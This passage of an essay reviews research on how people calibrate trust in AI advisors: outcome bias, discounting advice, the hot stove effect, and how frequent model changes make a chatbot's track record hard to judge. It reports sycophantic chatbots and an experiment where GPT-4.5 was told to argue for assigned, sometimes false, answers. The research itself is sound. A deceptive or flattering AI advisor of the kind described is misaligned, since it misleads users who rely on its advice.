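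The bias arises because later payoffs dilute a good start more than a bad one. Suppose the first two payoffs average +1. Ten more payoffs with a mean of zero bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and one more payoff follows, the expected average rises only to −2/3. Noisier payoffs make the bias larger, and with a standard deviation of 5, the average belief is about −0.7. Life decisions have very noisy outcomes, so this bias is a problem for anyone who judges advisors by a few early results.

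Learners who use Bayes' rule allow for the small sample, and Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average. But under standard assumptions (bell-curve payoffs and prior beliefs), most of them still slightly underrate the option, while a minority who rate it very highly bring the average up. So most users could underrate a chatbot even if they all reasoned perfectly.

How much the effect shapes real behaviour is less certain. Denrell cites good experimental support and notes that psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante's *Once bitten, twice shy* (2015) found that people who regret a good choice that turned out badly are less likely to make it again, even when it is still the best option. However, Fujikawa writes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that earlier research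 reached mixed conclusions about how well the effect describes people's choices. The effect may also be weaker for chatbots than for restaurants or employers, because going back to a chatbot takes almost no effort.

Giving every advisor a longer trial would reduce the bias, but Denrell and March point out that people who are slow to abandon a good option after bad luck are also slow to abandon a poor one.

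The hot stove effect should protect people from sycophantic advisors only if they see the results of the advice, because they keep consulting an advisor they overrate and so have more chances to discover its faults. The woman may stop asking a blunt chatbot within a month because she doesn't enjoy its answers. She would then miss the occasions when it was right, and she would spend more time talking with a flattering one but see few large results from its advice.

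### When the advisor changes before the results arrive

Even a patient user who kept careful notes would have trouble judging a chatbot by the results of its advice, because companies replace the models behind chatbots so often. OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT in August 2025, then introduced GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. By the end of the year, the model that someone had asked in July about opening a café had three successors. GPT-5 was the latest model for about three months, half as long as Levitt waited for his final survey. Models kept changing in 2026. Anthropic's study of conversations from that March and April already included results for the company's next model.

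Suppose a company replaces its AI model every six months, and the results of a large decision take three years. A woman who asks the current model for advice on such decisions receives each result six models later, so she will never see how a large decision turned out while still using the model that advised her on it.

The woman can still learn from old results if new models resemble old ones. Suppose each replacement has a 20% chance of resetting the chatbot's quality, so that it is again as likely to be good as poor. The chance that six replacements in a row cause no reset is 0.8^6, or 26%. Even if she knew for certain that the chatbot she consulted three years ago was good, she could be only 63% confident that today's is good too. If the chance of a reset were 5%, she could be 87% confident. The value of her record therefore depends on how much changes between models, which she has no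 good way to judge.

Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring. A personnel manager has learned from experience how well a test predicts performance. The local university then lowers its admission standards, and the strongest candidates stop applying. The manager doesn't know this and keeps using lessons from a different group of people. A chatbot's user can be in the same position when the model behind the product changes, especially if the product keeps its name and appearance.

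Hogarth and colleagues note that people can learn a pattern of change from experience, as they do with the seasons, so change doesn't always make an environment wicked. If every new model gave better advice than the last, the woman could treat her old results as a minimum and trust the current model somewhat more. But a model can improve at arithmetic without becoming more likely to disagree with her. For example, a user who judged Anthropic's next model by its predecessor would have missed the drop in sycophancy about relationships and trusted it too little on that subject. If a company's next model were more sycophantic, the user would trust it too much, which would probably do her more harm.

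Replacing the model matters much less for small questions whose answers the woman can check quickly, because she can repeat the checks with each new model. But those checks won't reveal whether a model is sycophantic.

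## Judging advice by how things turned out

A woman who opens a café on a chatbot's recommendation will probably judge the chatbot by how the café is doing in its third year, even though that reveals almost nothing about the chatbot. Experiments since the 1980s have found that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, and that they are more willing to hand further decisions to someone who has merely been lucky. If users treat AI advisors this way, their trust will depend on luck as well as on whether they agree with the advice, and a few early results could determine whether they trust an advisor.

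### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is rating a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about how good the decision was. Suppose the woman knows that 70 of every 100 cafés like hers do well, and that the chatbot based its advice on that figure. If she calls the advice bad because her café fails, she shows outcome bias. She already knew when she took the advice that 30 of every 100 such cafés fail, so her café's failure doesn't show that the advice was bad.

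Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The woman would show it if she came to believe that the café had always looked likely to fail. Hindsight bias can make outcome bias worse, but she can have outcome bias even if she remembers the 70% correctly.

Learning from results is different from both biases. If she didn't know the odds for cafés in her town and then watched eight out of ten close, she would be right to lower her estimate of the next one's chances. Whether she should also think less of the chatbot depends on whether it could have known the odds when she asked.

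### Surgeons, gamblers and two decks of cards

To isolate outcome bias, researchers have to give people everything the decision-maker knew, so that the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988) did this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students were told to judge the quality of the thinking and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but all seven had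 rated decisions higher when they turned out well. So had all four of the eight who thought they had ignored the results.

The next experiment, with 41 students, tested whether the bias arises because a death during surgery draws attention to the risk of death, which may then seem a stronger argument against operating. The students' ratings of the arguments shifted in this way when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test. So attention can explain only part of the bias.

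In medical cases, students might suspect that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey also tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome of the option not taken also affected ratings. Students rated the choice to take the certain $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. This effect probably matters less for advice about careers or marriages than for advice about shares, because people seldom find out what they missed in a career or marriage.

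In a fourth experiment, 29 students predicted how competent a physician would be in future, as if patients would use the prediction to choose one. Someone else always performed the operation, so surgical skill was irrelevant. Even students who said results should not affect the prediction rated physicians with good results higher, though only by 3.4 points on average on a 100-point scale. Most pairs of ratings were equal.

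The fifth experiment comes closest to measuring trust in an advisor. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student would make two choices for both of them, each time picking one of two decks of cards. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportion of red cards in the other. The students then said whether they would let the same person make two more choices, and how much they would pay or want to be paid for it.

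When the other student had picked the mystery deck first and won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let that person decide and one became less willing. When the other student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. But the loser had chosen better. A black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch to the ordinary one, and the loser drew black and switched. The winner also switched, despite drawing a red card, which is a reason to stay with the mystery deck.

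These results deserve some caution. The money in the card game was imaginary, and across all versions 67 of the 111 students did not change their minds at all. Several of the other experiments were small.

The effect has held up with a larger sample, though. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could adjust their answer by comparing the success with the failure. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. By psychologists' usual threshold of 0.8, the first gap is large and the second falls just short. The replication used a single scenario. It also had no version without a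 result, so it can't show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the result should count when judging the decision. Only 44 people said it probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Nearly everyone else either endorsed using the result or was neutral. The students in 1988 accepted that results should not count, so their bias looked like a lapse. Most people in the larger sample seem closer to believing that results should count, so pointing out the bias to them may not change much.

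### When results are fair evidence

People who judge decisions by their results have a point, because results outside the laboratory often carry information. Baron and Hershey explain that when a decision-maker knows things that the person judging the decision doesn't, the result can be a clue to them. If a space shuttle explodes and the public knows nothing about how engineers approved the launch, it is reasonable to suspect that they decided badly. The result becomes less useful as a clue as the judge learns more about what the decision-maker knew, and in the bypass case it is no use at all.

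Hershey and Baron returned to the question in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), asking in its subtitle when such judgment is justified. In a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) says they criticised other research for failing to establish that people who judge by outcomes are biased. Lipshitz objects that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". Applied to decisions, the fallacy would be to reason that because good decisions usually end well and this one ended well, it was probably a good decision.

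A good result makes it more probable that the decision was good. How much more depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that result is after a good decision than after a bad one.

Results are fair evidence for a chatbot's user. The chatbot has absorbed far more about leases and failure rates than the woman can check. She also can't tell whether the reasons it gives produced its recommendation, or whether it would have found equally good ones for the opposite course. So she has some reason to think better of it if the café does well. With the earlier success rates of 60% and 50%, one success should raise her confidence that she has a good advisor from 50% to 55%, and one failure should lower it to 44%. A larger change in either direction is outcome bias, even though she was right to take the result into account.

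Also, the more of the advice she can check directly, the less weight she should give the result. If she has checked the chatbot's rent arithmetic and found it correct, a bad year at the café is no reason to doubt it.

### Paying for coin-toss predictions

People overreact to an advisor's record even when they have good reason to think it is due to chance. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin tosses. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer tossed each time. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting or open it for free afterwards.

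The researchers divided the predictions so that about half the students would get a correct one in each round, however the coin landed. After four rounds, 23 students had seen only correct predictions. Similarly, some of a chatbot's users will get a run of correct advice by chance, while others won't.

Excluding the 55 students who paid in the first round, before seeing any record, about 9% of those whose first prediction was correct paid for the second. Among those who had seen four correct predictions, 43% paid for the fifth. That figure comes from at most 23 people, so it is unreliable, but the share rose with each successive correct prediction. Only 1% to 4% paid when the record was mixed. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% paid, perhaps because a source that is always wrong would be as useful as one that is always right.

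Powdthavee and Riyanto treat the purchases as a clear error, but some of the buyers may have suspected a trick. Suppose a student starts with a 1% belief that the envelopes are always right. Four correct predictions are 16 times more likely if the envelopes are always right than if they are guesses, so the student's belief should rise to about 14%. The next prediction then has a 57% chance of being correct, and paying 10 tokens for it makes sense for anyone planning to bet more than about 72. A student who started at one in a thousand would need to bet more than 600 tokens, twice what even the Singapore students had at the outset. So whether the buyers were foolish depends on how much reason they had to suspect a trick, and students may well expect tricks in a psychology laboratory.

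*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) tested something close to this by repeating the game with 750 students in Singapore and showing some of them a diagram of how the predictions had been divided up. These students were significantly less willing to pay after a streak of correct predictions, as we would expect if the others had suspected a hidden method. But when the 10 tokens went to a charity instead of the experimenter, students who had seen a streak were still more inclined to give, even though they knew it was due to chance. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people hoped to keep their luck going by doing a good deed.

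### People who choose advisors for a living

Evidence from pension funds suggests that people judge advisors by recent results even when they are experienced and the stakes are high. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) examined the choices of about 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension funds and similar plans and hire outside firms to invest the money. Between 1994 and 2003, sponsors tended to hire firms that had recently beaten the market benchmark by a wide margin, but those firms no longer beat it after being hired. Sponsors that replaced one firm with another would have done about as well by keeping the one they fired.

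Sponsors can't observe a manager's skill directly, and past returns are some evidence of it, so relying on them isn't strictly outcome bias. The sponsors' mistake was to treat a few good years as much stronger evidence than they were. Some may have known the evidence was weak but hired recent winners because that choice is easier to defend to a board.

Aiyer and colleagues cite two other findings in which people's reliance on outcomes is harder to excuse. In an experiment on financial agents, people's trust in an agent depended on how a risky investment had turned out, even though the outcome was random. Basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it carried almost no information. A coach can learn practically the same thing about a strategy from a one-point loss as from a one-point win.

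### Reactions to an AI's record

People might treat an AI's record differently from a person's, seeing it either as the output of a machine or as a sign of skill. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 810. Everyone saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures. One group believed the sequences were an AI model's predictions of share prices, another believed they were a person's predictions, and a third believed they were rolls of a die, where a roll succeeded if it beat an unknown but fixed number. After each sequence, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

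The share of participants who counted on the next outcome was higher when most of the eight outcomes had been successes than when most had been failures, by 61 percentage points for the human forecaster, 56 for the AI and 30 for the die. The difference between the human and the AI was not significant in a simple comparison, but it was in a regression that used every individual answer. After a recent run of successes, participants also expected the die to start failing, but on average they expected little of this from the AI or the human. Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human", and this evidence suggests that they judge an AI's record much as they would a person's.

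A strong reaction may be reasonable in this task. The answer was yes or no, so even a slight edge justified a yes. The comparison with the die is more revealing, because participants gave the record the most weight when judging share guesses, where it probably deserved the least. The die's record was quite informative. If the number to beat was equally likely to be anything from one to six, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of another. Someone guessing whether a share will rise tomorrow is probably right about half the time, whatever happened with the last eight guesses.

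The experiment also tested the effect of luck. Many of the sequences had occurred more than once in the original data, sometimes followed by a success and sometimes by a failure. The researchers could therefore use real outcomes to make the most common answers mostly right for some participants and mostly wrong for others. They then told participants their scores and let them choose an AI or a human for one last sequence. Among those who had been judging an AI's predictions, 65% stayed with the AI when the outcomes had been arranged in their favour and 47% when they had not. Among those who had been judging a human's predictions, 25% and 12% stayed with the human. The overall effect of luck was statistically significant, but only in an analysis that the researchers had not planned. Herold and colleagues had planned to test whether luck affected loyalty to an AI and to a human differently,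 and they found no sign that it did.

Participants in the Helsinki experiment judged a record as observers, whereas a chatbot's user decides whether to act on each piece of advice. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied such decisions at the University of Mainz using rock-paper-scissors. In the main part of the experiment, 88 players each played 50 rounds against another person. In each round, they made a choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched. The table gives the share who rejected the algorithm's advice in the next round.

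| In the previous round, the player | and won | and drew | and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| followed the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| rejected the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

After following the advice, players responded differently to a win, a draw and a loss. After rejecting it, they treated a draw like a win, and only a loss made them reconsider. Gill and colleagues interpret this as self-serving, since players held the algorithm to a stricter standard than themselves. Players who had followed the advice and lost were also more likely to reject it next time if they could see that their own first choice would have won.

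A single round gave players very weak evidence of whether the algorithm helped. Consistently following it raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, making a win only 1.14 times as likely. Someone who was 50% sure that the algorithm helped should have moved to 53% after a win and 46% after a loss. Over 50 rounds that small edge would have added up, but players rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their own choice and finished with an average score of 50.13, where 50 is a tie.

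Noise can also lower trust in an advisor whose advice is close to the best available. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day. Most participants received suggestions from an AI. When daily demand varied only between 450 and 550 loaves, average trust in the AI rose from 4.41 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. When it varied between 50 and 950, trust fell from 4.47 to 3.82. Yet only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the AI would have, and those in the noisy version could have earned 27% more by always following it.

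But people relied on the AI more when demand was noisy, following it in 48% of rounds compared with 38% when demand was steady, perhaps because they trusted their own guesses even less. Altintas and colleagues found that people trusted the AI more if they could see its total earnings next to their own. A running total averages out much of the daily luck, but people can't keep one for a chatbot's advice on careers and marriages.

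### Advice about one's own life

No published study appears to have tested outcome bias in people's judgments of AI advice about life decisions. The experiments with AI used share prices, a children's game and bread orders, and participants saw the results within minutes. In a simple, direct test, researchers could show people the same conversation about opening a café, state the odds, vary only how the café did, and ask how much they would trust the chatbot with their next decision.

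Such a test would still ignore that the woman made the decision herself. Baron and Hershey did not examine how people judge their own decisions, though they thought it likely that people take credit for good luck and reproach themselves for bad. The woman could also blame her advisor. But if she behaves like the players in Mainz, she will apply a double standard after middling results rather than after failures. If she opened the café on the chatbot's advice and it just broke even, she would be a little less ready to follow the chatbot next time than if the café had done well. If she opened it against the chatbot's advice, she would count breaking even as a success and be just as ready to overrule the chatbot again.

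## How much weight people give advice, and how feedback changes it

People usually have an opinion before they hear advice, so they have to decide how much the advice should change it. Psychologists have measured this for decades, mostly with questions that have a right answer and advice that is just a number. Newer experiments use chatbots that give reasons for their advice. Together, these studies test the argument's first premise, that people revise their trust in an advisor based on what they observe. The premise holds up fairly well when people get prompt feedback on whether the advisor was right. Without that feedback, people may reject an advisor's false claims and still follow its next piece of advice.

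### Measuring the weight of advice

In the judge-advisor procedure, a participant (the judge) gives an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and one from another student picked at random, and could revise their answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, but Yaniv never showed them the correct dates.

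The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advisor's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the advisor says 1830. If the judge settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 20/75, or 0.27. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

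The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. But the advisors were about as accurate as the judges, so it would have been sensible to move roughly halfway toward the advice. The canal opened in 1869, so a judge who averaged 1905 and 1830 would have been off by only a year or two. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate that the best weights averaged 0.44. The students were therefore discounting advice, which means giving it less weight than its accuracy justified.

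Yaniv's students lost little accuracy by giving advice too little weight. Averaging helps because one person's errors partly cancel another's. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice a weight of w multiplies the variance of the error by (1 − w)² + w². A weight of 0.5 then reduces the typical error by 29%, and a weight of 0.27 still reduces it by 22%. The students reduced their average error by 20%, from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved their final answers by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

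The woman with the café plan can't count on the same protection. She could move a quarter of the way towards a chatbot's estimate of her rent, but whether to open the café is a yes-or-no decision. In decisions like that, a partial change of mind either changes what the person does or has no effect.

### Why people prefer their own opinion

Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their own view. The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. Some of this difference was reasonable, since well-informed students have less to gain from a randomly chosen student's advice.

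In a second experiment with 48 students, the better informed gave less weight to advice far from their own estimate (0.17) than to advice close to it (0.33). The less informed gave advice about half the weight at any distance.

Yaniv doubts that people discount advice out of vanity, because a general tendency to overrate oneself doesn't readily explain why the weight they gave advice depended on how much they knew. He also doubts that they were trying to look consistent, since they answered in private and earned money for accuracy.

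If people discount advice because it comes without reasons, they should discount a chatbot's advice less than a bare number, since a chatbot can give as many reasons as they want.

### How advisors gain and lose a reputation

People also adjust the weight they give to particular advisors. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this in three studies and tested in a fourth how much people would pay for advice. Participants gave good advisors more weight than poor ones, though they discounted advice from both. They formed opinions of advisors quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger relate this to other psychologists' observations that bad information counts for more than good when people form impressions, and that trust is easier to destroy than to build.

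This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose good advisors answer 90% of simple factual questions correctly and poor ones 50%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that an advisor is good by 1.8, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2, so it takes nearly three correct answers to make up for one mistake. At the success rates given earlier for life decisions, though, a failure is only slightly stronger evidence than a success. Losing confidence in a chatbot after one wrong answer about licence fees therefore makes more sense than losing it after one disappointing year at the café.

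Judges could tell good advisors from poor ones to some extent even without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists three cues that Yaniv and Kleinberger thought their judges might have used. The first is the width of the range that advisors gave along with each date. An advisor who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 has no idea of the answer. The second is a very poor guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, which shows ignorance. The third is a close guess, such as 1778, which may match something the judge half remembers.

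Yaniv's 2004 paper includes evidence that half-remembered facts help people judge advice. In a third experiment, a computer created advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's estimate or subtracting it. Students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than away from it, even though their own estimates had been wrong. Among better-informed students, when the advice was a moderate distance from their estimate, the weights were 0.33 for advice towards the truth and 0.23 for advice away from it.

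The woman can use the same cues on topics she knows something about. If the chatbot's figure for rents on her street is a tenth of what her neighbours pay, she will notice. She can't spot a similar error in its failure rates for cafés if she has no idea what the real rates are.

### Starting out too optimistic

People tend to expect advisors to be good before seeing any evidence. Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, showed 26 people three imaginary financial advisors who predicted whether a share would rise or fall. The advisors were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. In each of 108 rounds, participants bet for or against an advisor before seeing his prediction, and then found out whether he was right.

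Participants learned to tell the best advisor from the worst, betting on the best in 84% of rounds and the worst in 23%. But they also bet on the middle one in 67%, although he was no better than a coin. Those bets cost them nothing on average, so their own predictions are better evidence of a mistake. When they had to predict a share themselves, they followed the middle advisor's recommendation 68% of the time, which lowered their earnings. At the end, they estimated his accuracy at 58%, so their stated opinion of him was less inflated than their behaviour.

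Leong and Zaki fitted two models to the bets. In one, people start with some expectation and update it by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to recent results. The other adds confirmation bias, the tendency to play down evidence against what one already believes. Someone who expects an advisor to be right more than half the time counts his successes in full but treats each mistake as partly a success:

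perceived likelihood of a mistake = (1 − b) × its true likelihood + b × the likelihood of a success

Here b is the distance between the advisor's estimated accuracy and 0.5. Suppose a participant estimates that an advisor is 70% accurate, so b is 0.2, and wonders whether the advisor's true accuracy is 75% or 50%. The probability of a mistake is 0.25 for a 75% advisor and 0.50 for a 50% advisor, so a mistake should halve the odds that the advisor is the better one. With the bias, the first probability rises to 0.35 and the second stays at 0.50, so the odds fall by only 30%.

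The biased model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better, and it estimated their average starting belief in an advisor's accuracy at 62%. Leong and Zaki argue that the optimism lasts only if people both start out optimistic and learn with the bias, because the bias only preserves initial optimism that experience would otherwise correct.

A second experiment, with 30 people, supports this. Each advisor had a star rating, supposedly based on past performance. Two advisors were right half the time, but one had three stars and the other had two. Participants bet on the first in 76% of rounds and on the second in 42%, and later followed their recommendations at similar rates. In a third experiment, the ratings came from earlier participants and passed on their optimism in exaggerated form. App-store ratings and recommendations from friends could spread unearned trust in a chatbot in the same way.

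These findings seem to conflict with Yaniv and Kleinberger's, since people who explain away mistakes should be slow to stop trusting an advisor. The difference may be how easily people can blame a mistake on bad luck. Bad luck doesn't explain dating the US Constitution to 1450, but even a competent forecaster sometimes gets a share price wrong. A café's results are more like share prices, so a user who starts out optimistic could probably excuse her chatbot's mistakes for a long time.

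### Chatbots that were always wrong

Before chatbots were common, researchers debated whether people trusted computers too little or too much. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who did worse. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave an estimate more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both effects can be real, since seeing an algorithm fail may change how people treat it. However, these findings may not fully apply to chatbots, which can defend their answers, because the research mostly used forecasts without explanations.

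Jones and colleagues tested how people respond to a chatbot's track record when the chatbot can argue for its answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard, and students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the advisor which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things, but they told students only that it might not always be correct.

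In the first four conversations, the advisor was right every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. In all three groups, it agreed with the student's original answer in two of the four conversations. After each conversation, students answered the question again and learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had felt unsure about.

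On the final question, 95% of students switched to the advisor's answer if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last figure is remarkable because four wrong answers out of four are much stronger evidence than most people get about an advisor. Students were so unsure of the answer that about 40% might have switched by chance, but 61% is still significantly more. Most relied on the advisor despite having little trust in it, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

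The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the correct answers. The advisor then persuaded about nine in ten, whatever its record. A third experiment confirmed the effect of feedback by randomly assigning 420 students to receive it or not. This time, the final question was one that the student had answered correctly and felt 95% sure about, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the chatbot and got feedback, it persuaded 67% if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong. The difference between those last two figures was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that students without feedback favored either advisor.

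The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the final conversation of each experiment.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | How sure people were at first | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | yes | unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | no | unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | yes | very sure | 67% | not tested | 21% |
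| 3, chatbot | no | very sure | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, chatbot | yes | sure | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | yes | sure | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Students without feedback were still less likely to accept false claims than true ones. In the first two experiments combined, the advisor's first conversation, before it had any record, persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when its claim was true and 57% when it was false. Students' confidence in their own answers seems to explain much of this gap. Across all four experiments, true claims had almost no advantage over false ones with people who were 50% sure of their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

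The students who resisted false claims did not come to distrust the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. The woman might likewise dismiss the chatbot's claim about rents on her street as a slip, then accept its figures for profit margins, which she can't check.

### Chatbots against human advisors

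The fourth experiment compared a chatbot, this time GPT-5, with human advisors. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65%. In the final conversation, 90% of people ended up agreeing with the chatbot if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. The human advisors' record made no significant difference.

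This result doesn't show that people simply have faith in machines. The researchers didn't tell people which kind of advisor they had, although 94% of those with the chatbot guessed correctly. The human advisors were other participants, not experts, and they often had to defend an answer they had rejected. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. People have little reason to think better of an advisor who argues badly for a correct answer, and the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations even when defending a true answer, compared with about 5% for the chatbot.

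Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. High initial trust is well supported, since the chatbot persuaded over 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation. It is less certain that people don't gain trust. When the researchers compared conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to be right, a perfect record raised its success rate at persuading people from 74% to 90%, though the gain was not clearly significant in a broader comparison.

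The students' heavy initial reliance on the chatbot was also fairly sensible. They were right about half the time on their own, and an ordinary chatbot would probably do much better on school physics. But without feedback, they never found out that this one had been told to mislead them.

Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to personal advice. The first three used students at one American university and a model that OpenAI has since retired. Each person had only five conversations, typically lasting a minute or two in the first experiment, and earned nothing extra for being right. The researchers didn't test American adults without feedback, so the most worrying result comes only from students. Someone deciding about their own savings would have more reason to think carefully, which could help, because students who said they enjoyed hard thinking were somewhat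 harder to persuade. Students who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

### Why people discount some advice and defer to other advice

A weight of 0.27 is compatible with a persuasion rate of 89% because the two measure different things. Weight of advice is how far someone moves toward the advisor's answer, while Jones and colleagues counted how many people changed sides. Suppose confidence runs from 100 for complete certainty in one's own answer to −100 for complete certainty in the advisor's. Someone who starts at 21, the average for the final question in the first experiment, changes sides after moving 21 of the 121 points to the advisor's end of the scale, a weight of 0.17. Someone who starts at 95 has to move 95 of 195 points, a weight of 0.49. A weight of 0.27 is therefore enough to switch the first person but not the second.

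If we treat the advisor as completely certain, we can convert the average changes in confidence into rough weights in the same way. The weight comes to about 0.7 in the second experiment, where students were unsure and had a conversation, and about 0.4 in the third, where they were very sure. Instead of having a conversation, some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint in which an AI assistant named the answer. They gave it a weight of about 0.2, close to what Yaniv's students gave each other's dates.

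So the two kinds of experiment agree more than they first appear to. People discount a bare answer from an AI much as they discount one from a person. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts, with average weights of 0.38 and 0.41 for two kinds of AI and 0.44 for a human expert. People discount advice less when they are unsure of themselves and when the advisor can argue for its answer, as Yaniv's explanation predicts. In a conversation, an AI can give reasons for its answer, but it can do so just as readily when the answer is false.

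People usually ask a chatbot for personal advice because they are unsure, and they usually get arguments along with the answer. So the experiments on date estimates are probably a poor guide to how much weight they will give the advice, and the experiments with conversations are probably a better one.

### What people learn from prompt feedback

Other experiments confirm that people can learn about an AI when they see results immediately. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were correct, using only the confidence it stated. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but it overstated its confidence to some participants and understated it to others. After each of 50 judgments, participants learned whether they had been right.

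Participants with the overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten judgments to 87% in the last ten, and those with the underconfident AI improved from 62% to 88%. Participants began somewhat optimistic, as Leong and Zaki's did, and the researchers' model implies that they first expected an AI reporting 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time.

A fourth group had a harder task because their AI was right more often when its stated confidence was lower. This group improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of its members failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People seem able to learn that a signal is exaggerated, but many don't learn that it is reversed, even after 50 clear results in about nine minutes. A user whose chatbot praised her worst plans the most would face this harder task with far fewer results to learn from.

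Feedback can also lead people to rely more on an AI whose advice is good. In two experiments, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, had about 1,500 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first prediction, saw an AI's, and revised their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, and some learned the outcome after each couple.

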